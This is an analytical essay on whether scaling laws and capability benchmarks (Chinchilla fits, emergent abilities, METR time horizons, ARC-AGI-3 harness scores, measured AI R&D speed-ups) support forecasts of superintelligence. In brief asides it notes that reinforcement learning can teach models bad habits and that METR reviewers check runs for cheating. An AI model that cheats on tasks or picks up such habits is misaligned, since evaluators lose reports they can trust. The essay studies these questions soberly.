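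Scaling laws can still forecast loss well. Researchers trained a set of models, called Delphi, with a single recipe to study scaling. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the researchers predicted the loss of seven larger runs to within about 0.02 on average. The largest used 333 times as much compute as any run available for fitting.

When *Meta Models* fitted the standard Chinchilla formula to 81 smaller Delphi runs, however, the formula mispredicted the loss of the larger runs by an average of 0.149. That is more than the 0.12 gain from a hundredfold increase in the table above, although the two losses are only roughly comparable because they were measured on different texts. The choice of formula can also make a large difference. *Skaling* (2026) tested a revised version that predicted the most distant runs far better than the Chinchilla formula in one test (an error of 1.57 against 9.82)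 but barely better in another (2.32 against 2.46).

A careful team that uses a consistent training recipe can predict a model's loss well. The public can't easily check whether a company has done this, and someone who plugs numbers into a published formula may get a badly wrong prediction.

### From loss to ability

A model with a lower loss is usually more capable, but not at everything. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection, and it answered 67% of conceptual physics questions correctly, compared with Gopher's 49%. But it scored lower than Gopher on college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of those differences may be due to chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites stronger evidence from 2023 that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially in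 what they do well.

Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Most tokens are easy or unimportant, and a model can lower its loss by getting better at punctuation, common phrases or sports reports. An important skill, such as finding a flaw in a computer program, may affect only a small fraction of the tokens.

#### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argues that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly, with a series of models scoring near zero, or no better than guessing, on a test until one above a certain size did well.

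If abilities could arrive without warning, a dangerous one might too, so people had a reason to worry about the next model even if the current one was harmless.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p¹⁰.

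| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Token accuracy, in the middle column, rises steadily, while accuracy on complete answers, in the last column, stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A researcher who reported only complete answers would see a sudden new ability in models whose token accuracy had improved gradually.

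Schaeffer and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family to test whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. They asked for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in different ways. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. With more test questions, they found that even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all, got more right than chance would explain.

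More than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct choice highest. BIG-Bench often scores the same task by several rules, so the figure does not simply reflect how often these two are used.

*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), suggested that the result might put "that particular concern about AI to bed". I don't think the result is enough to do that.

 

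The all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and an attack on a computer network that fails at one step may achieve nothing. A rise in that score from 11% to 60% changes what people can do with a model, even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

Jumps in ability are hard to forecast even when they can be explained afterward, because a small error in predicted token accuracy can become a large error in predicted complete answers. If a forecaster expects the next model to get 90% of tokens right and it gets 95%, they will predict that about 35% of ten-token answers will be fully correct, when the true figure is about 60%. The forecaster also needs a measure that changes smoothly before the ability appears, and nobody knows what that would be for a skill like planning a research project.

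The independence assumption isn't true either, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that hasn't learned to carry will get several digits wrong together, and may get them all right once it learns. The approximation still matches the arithmetic results fairly well, but may not match results on other tasks. Later researchers have also found some jumps that persist under different scoring.

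### Recent attempts to forecast abilities

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and fell, or got worse as the loss improved.

Small changes in the experiment could alter the pattern. One test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in the earlier study but a clean one in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

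This is evidence against predicting a particular ability from a loss curve, but it doesn't show that most abilities are unpredictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues reused data from two projects, one of which had models with at most a billion parameters. A test can seem to show no trend because the models are too similar. This happened with one set of yes-or-no questions, which showed a clearer trend across a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues also expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties.

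Some newer methods predict task performance more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that learns from the past scores of many public models instead of assuming a formula. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions for two Llama-2 models after accounting for how much information the prompt contained. But a low average error can hide a rare large error on one task, and people worried about a dangerous ability would care about that error.

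van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackled the hardest case, in which all the small models score near zero and leave no trend to extend. They made the problems easier by giving the models help, for example by showing them part of a worked solution. With enough help, even small models got some answers right. Accuracy rose smoothly as the help increased, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit one formula to both, then set the help to zero to predict how a large model would do alone.

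One experiment tested whether hints improve predictions of model accuracy, using the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, accuracy stayed near zero until training compute reached about 10²² operations, and at 10²³ it was 25.9%. A standard formula fitted to models trained with no more than 10²⁰ operations missed that score by 13 percentage points, while the best version using hints came within 3 points. Across several families of models and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

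On these problems, the small models were making progress that didn't show in their scores. But the method requires either a correct solution to draw hints from or a stronger model to provide the help. People have no correct solutions to problems they can't solve, so the method can't easily be extended to the superhuman abilities that people fear most. Van Adrichem and colleagues also left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, because there was nothing to predict.

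### What "scaling" means now

Kaplan and Hoffmann studied pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train the model, which includes teaching it to follow instructions. Since late 2024 they have scaled up post-training based on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding.

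Models trained this way write out long chains of working before they answer, so developers can also improve results by using more compute on each answer. A simpler way to use extra compute is to have the model make several attempts, since the best can be much better than a typical one, as with GPT-3's Guardian essay, but someone or something still has to pick out the right one. Software tests can often do that for a computer program, but nothing today can do it for a forecast about the economy in ten years.

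Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 formula has a term for reinforcement learning or for time spent answering. A developer pays for training once per model, but extra work at answer time costs money on every question. A company that says its models improve with scale may therefore be describing something those formulas don't cover. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that models with similar training compute can differ widely after post-training.

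#### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that until 2025 each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. To stay on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, equal to a million GPT-2 training runs, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

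OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a more conventional step up in size, in February 2025. The newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, put its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models from Meta to estimate how much the extra compute should improve performance, and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted, or better. But Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

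| Model | Approximate training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10²¹ | Transformer's comparison |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens |
| GPT-4 | 10²⁵ | The hundredfold trend |
| GPT-4.5 | 10²⁶ | tmychow's estimate of ten times GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's estimate |

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal mainly to new post-training methods. Developers had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

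OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments, while it was under pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside, because OpenAI keeps its figures private. But its explanation, that OpenAI moved its spending to where an extra dollar bought more, fits the known facts better than the "scaling is dead" headlines that Transformer describes.

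The shift toward post-training can't continue at the same rate for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further growth after that would make the training run much more expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

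### Data, power and money

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated by one method that the ideal amount of data for a model with 10 trillion parameters is 292 trillion tokens, more than 200 times what Chinchilla used, and by another method that it is 1,425 trillion. They tested models that see each text about once, so a developer who runs out of new text and repeats the old can't rely on the same formula. Developers can also use models to generate more training material, or use reinforcement learning, which needs problems instead of ordinary text. However, Epoch AI lists the supply of good problems as another possible bottleneck.

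Developers may also choose not to follow the ideal ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Companies often train a smaller model on far more data than the ratio suggests because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

An older forum post, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, predicted that rules on land, limits on energy production and construction times would hold back the growth of training runs. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company already had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute, in remarks collected in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

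Cost also limits scaling. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, cost about $500 million. At the same price per unit of compute, a hundred times as much compute would cost about $50 billion, over five times OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025. Cheaper chips and better methods would lower the cost, but final training runs are only part of it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

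### The argument from scaling to superintelligence

Put together, the argument needs at least six premises, and the scaling laws directly support only the first.

| Premise | Support from scaling laws | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More parameters, data and compute lower a model's loss | Strong, within the tested range | Little |
| 2. This will continue at much larger scales | Partial; forecasts have worked at hundreds of times the fitted compute | Larger training runs |
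| 3. A lower loss brings greater ability at almost every intellectual task | Weak | Tests across many kinds of task |
| 4. Developers will be able to keep scaling | None; the laws give the price but not the supply | Trends in data, power, chips and investment |
| 5. Models will go far beyond the best human minds instead of levelling off near them | None | Results on problems that people can't solve |
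| 6. This will happen soon | None | Rates of progress and the record of past forecasts |

A defender of the argument can say that Premise 3 doesn't require predicting any particular ability. You can be confident that a two-year-old will learn thousands of words without knowing which one comes next. Similarly, larger models have gained skills across many subjects at once, even when researchers failed to predict individual scores. A sceptic can answer that superintelligence has to extend to virtually every field, and that average performance can rise while a few weaknesses persist. One of those weaknesses might be in an ability essential for running a company or doing original science.

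A sceptic can point to diminishing returns, since halving the remaining loss takes about a hundred times the compute, and halving it twice takes ten thousand times. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance seems to rise. But the formula describes a fixed way of training, and developers keep finding better ones, such as the post-training methods that Epoch AI thinks reduced the compute needed by a factor of ten. The ten-token example also shows that a steady or even shrinking gain in prediction can produce a large gain in useful work.

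Premise 5 is harder to judge because the loss measures how well a model predicts what people write, including their mistakes. A perfect predictor of student essays would predict the errors too. This is a good reason to doubt that pre-training alone leads to superintelligence, and GPT-3's developers expected pure prediction to hit limits. But nothing in the formula sets a limit at human ability. Predicting the last line of a correct calculation can require doing the calculation, even one that its author needed a computer for. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for correct answers rather than for sounding like a person, so it could take a model past its human examples wherever answers can be reliably checked. How far it could go in fields without such checks is an open question.

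The argument that superintelligence is an existential risk needs a seventh premise, that the system would do catastrophic harm and people could not stop it. A falling loss is not evidence for or against this premise. Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable and also teach it bad habits, as OpenAI found after the attack on Hugging Face.

The formulas contain no dates, so any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive depends on guesses about how fast developers will scale. Such guesses can easily be wrong, as Epoch AI's figures show. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, models two and a half years after GPT-4 would have used about 56 times as much compute as it did. Most of the leading models in that period used less than three times as much as GPT-4, and they still improved a great deal.

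## What capability tests say about general intelligence

Tests of finished models directly measure what the models can do, which scaling laws predict poorly. The results include the effects of reinforcement learning and of extra time spent answering. But a test can include only tasks that someone has thought of and knows how to grade, so a high score is strong evidence about those tasks and weaker evidence about others.

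### How METR measures a time horizon

An ordinary benchmark wears out quickly. GPT-2 would have scored zero on questions that challenge GPT-5, and recent models get nearly full marks on anything GPT-2 could do, so no single exam shows progress over many years. METR got round this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by ranking tasks according to how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

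1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. The set it adopted in January 2026 has 228 of them.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It records the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For the remaining tasks it estimates the time.
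3. Each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

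For example, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. These figures imply that b is about 1. On the same curve, the model would complete a 64-hour task one time in five, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because a few broken tasks would distort them, so the 10-minute figure is only an illustration. But it shows that a model can be capable of a 16-hour task and still be far from reliable enough to be safely left alone with one.

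| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
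| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from the January update from METR (2026). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

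The January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The exact rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. It is much safer to conclude that the horizon grew enormously, because even the lower bound for Opus 4.5 is about 25 times the upper bound for GPT-4.

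METR's longest time horizon estimates are the least reliable. METR warns that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite", and only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

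The same update showed that models were weak at two tasks whose answers a program can't look up. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

#### What a long horizon means for ordinary work

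METR's chart has become a source of public unease. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls it an obsession among researchers and Wall Street investors. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked".

METR's time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and a model usually finishes them much faster. According to METR, a "16-hour horizon" doesn't mean that AI can work unattended for 16 hours or do every job that takes a person two days. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an employee who knows the code. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always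 failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger them. He says the tasks are unrealistic, because few of them penalize mistakes and none involves working with anyone else, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good objections to using the chart to forecast job losses, but they cast less doubt on the trend. If the professionals METR paid were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would mislead only if the distortion grew with task length, which is possible because METR has had to estimate how long people take on most of the long tasks.

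METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to skills beyond software, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model could therefore complete programming tasks that take a person a week but fail at other tasks that take minutes.

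### How quickly the hard benchmarks fell

Researchers designed several recent benchmarks to stay difficult for years, and models have passed or nearly passed them in months.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules | Low single digits (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
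| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The FrontierMath scores come from slightly different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI, which runs it, found errors in 42% of all its problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in the top tier instead of 50. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the problems. But the corrections can't account for a rise from 5% to the 98% that OpenAI reports for Astra.

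Mathematics matters to the argument about superintelligence because a model could surpass the best mathematicians and demonstrate it. In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. By that account, the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a major claim. If the proof stands, though, the model could not have remembered it, because no earlier proof existed.

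### Two scores on one day

Astra has two results for the ARC-AGI-3 row of the table. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested the model on the day of its release and published scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

In ARC-AGI-3 a player gets a small turn-based game with no rules or stated goal, and has to work both out by trying things. People can solve every game. A language model can't play alone, so testers connect it to the game through a program called a harness, which describes the current state, passes on the model's moves and decides what the model can remember from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from two harnesses:

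- The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The model writes notes, and only the notes it chooses to keep carry forward.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses the record when it gets too long.

Under the Standard harness, Astra could recall its earlier reasoning only through the notes it had written. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers let it do. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Astra seems to have been able to work out the games nearly always, and the Standard harness seems to have mostly tested how well it took notes. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the same two features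 did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A journalist could therefore use Astra's results to report either that OpenAI's best model scores less than two-thirds of full marks on puzzles that ordinary people can solve, or that it has reached human level. Both scores are real and came from the same organization on the same day.

Astra's 99.9% score got more attention than its 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits making the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, an eightfold increase instead of nearly thirteenfold. Buntz (2026) made the distinction in a headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

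I think the higher score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn a strange game, because people will use it with its memory features on. The lower score is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to pass under the Standard conditions.

Astra was also efficient. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of moves for each level among those who finished. Using the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

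ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games in its benchmark have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. If every AGI must be able to learn such games, failing them would show that a system is not AGI, but passing them would not show that it is.

### Whether one number can measure general intelligence

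Since any one test is narrow, researchers have tried combining many. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula like the one for time horizons:

expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The index gives each model one value for capability and each benchmark two values, one for difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores, so the index can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and Astra scores 167.

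Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so one number can summarize a model's results fairly well. That is some evidence of a general ability. But developers improve many skills at once when they release a new model, so scores could rise together even if the skills had little to do with each other, as height and vocabulary do in a growing child.

Epoch AI has found that progress sped up on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, and programs can easily check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work. An index built from existing benchmarks is also biased toward these subjects.

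Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one point always means the same amount of extra capability, as one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. If he is right, a score can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, and "AI is accelerating" has no clear meaning until someone picks a scale.

The same year of progress looks steady on the Epoch index and explosive on the time horizon, the two best-known scales, so people who want to reassure or frighten the public can choose the scale that suits them. The Epoch index has been rising roughly in a straight line, by 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports a figure of 16.4 for OpenAI's internal version. Naam notes that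 each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a rise of about five points on the index. A rise of 15 points would then correspond to three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the time horizon.

#### A profile instead of a total

Dan Hendrycks, who organized the 2023 extinction statement, wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025) with Dawn Song and others. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed and several kinds of memory.

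GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's scores were very uneven, with the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. No healthy person has this combination of abilities, so describing such a model simply as more or less intelligent than a human will mislead.

The profile of scores seems more useful to me than the total. A model with full marks in nine areas and zero for long-term memory would score 90%, yet it could not learn a job over several months, so it might be much less than nine-tenths of the way to replacing a colleague. The equal weights are also a choice, and a list of abilities based on people may suit machines badly. A program can partly make up for poor memory by rereading a large file of notes, as Astra did in the games. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues think such workarounds hide the gap instead of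 closing it, but an employer might not care if the work gets done.

These totals also predate the 2026 models. Astra would presumably score higher, but its mathematics results are no basis for estimating how much higher, because GPT-5 already had full marks in that subject.

### Test scores and real work

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at its researchers' own tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work made a large difference:

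| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

In METR's tests, Astra succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people roughly 40 hours, but at OpenAI it reaches that success rate only at tasks of about three hours. Much of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to the project. Naam says an expert who knows the project might work up to ten times as fast, which would reduce the 40 hours to as little as 4.

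The gap between benchmark estimates and performance on company tasks is harder to explain when the work has to be reliable. By Naam's calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, even though he had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible tasks. He concludes that the charts behind many predictions of imminent superintelligence are "badly misleading" about what AI can do today.

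Success rates on real work are also hard to interpret, because researchers decide which tasks to give an agent, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed as the models improved. The rate will overstate the models' ability if people give agents only the easy jobs, and understate their progress if the jobs get harder every month. METR's tests avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks. I would trust METR's results more on whether models are improving, and OpenAI's data more on how much an office can rely on them.

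*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the company's agents still failed about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they tried alone. Both can be true, because an intern who sometimes completes a project of several days can still need a lot of supervision.

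### AI that speeds up AI research

None of these results shows that an intelligence explosion has begun. Good's argument depends on AI being able to improve AI, and on each improvement making the next one come sooner.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic was measuring itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings. The share can't keep growing at this rate for long, because another 26-fold increase would put it above 100%. It also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take half as long. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of it instantly.

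Speed is therefore better evidence than share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling, but in the private version it was less certain and called a doubling plausible.

Anthropic let METR check, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks there. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main results:

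- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.
- It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
- It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about that.

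METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026). A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may spend the time saved waiting for experiments to finish.

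METR's estimate is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is not very strong evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal growth look like acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change.

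Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details would have given rivals a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason is fair, but without those details the public has to rely on METR's judgement about a frightening subject.

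#### A speed-up and an explosion

If METR is right, Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising, which depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and the gaps keep shrinking. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

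The trend line in METR's data became about twice as steep around October 2025. This could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a single jump to a faster, steady pace. Telling them apart will take several more generations of models, which may be too late for a useful warning. thezvi writes that "a naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development, less than a year away. That is possible, but a year of data from one company isn't enough to establish it.

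People also still supply most of the key ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes interviews with the researchers behind OpenAI's recent models. The pre-training researchers said that people came up with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Post-training and safety researchers said all of their key ideas still came from people. One researcher had no confidence that this advantage would last.

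### Where the sceptics were wrong, and where the alarm goes too far

AI progress continued after GPT-5 disappointed its users in August 2025, although commentators said at the time that it had stalled. Within 13 months, the best score on FrontierMath's top tier was close to perfect, and the time horizon had grown from a few hours to about a week.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is also strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat patterns from their training data. The benchmark's games are new to every player, and Astra needed fewer moves than people did, though the designers had expected AI to need many more.

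Some early doubts about METR's chart also look weaker now. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the chart was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI. That was reasonable when the horizon seemed to be doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to about 6 hours by September 2026. If Astra's horizon is a working week, it is more than six times that long.

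Gary Marcus's narrower doubt held up better. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he dismissed a spring 2025 prediction that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks lasting over an hour. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than a quarter of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Critics still have a good case that tidy tests exaggerate performance on untidy work.

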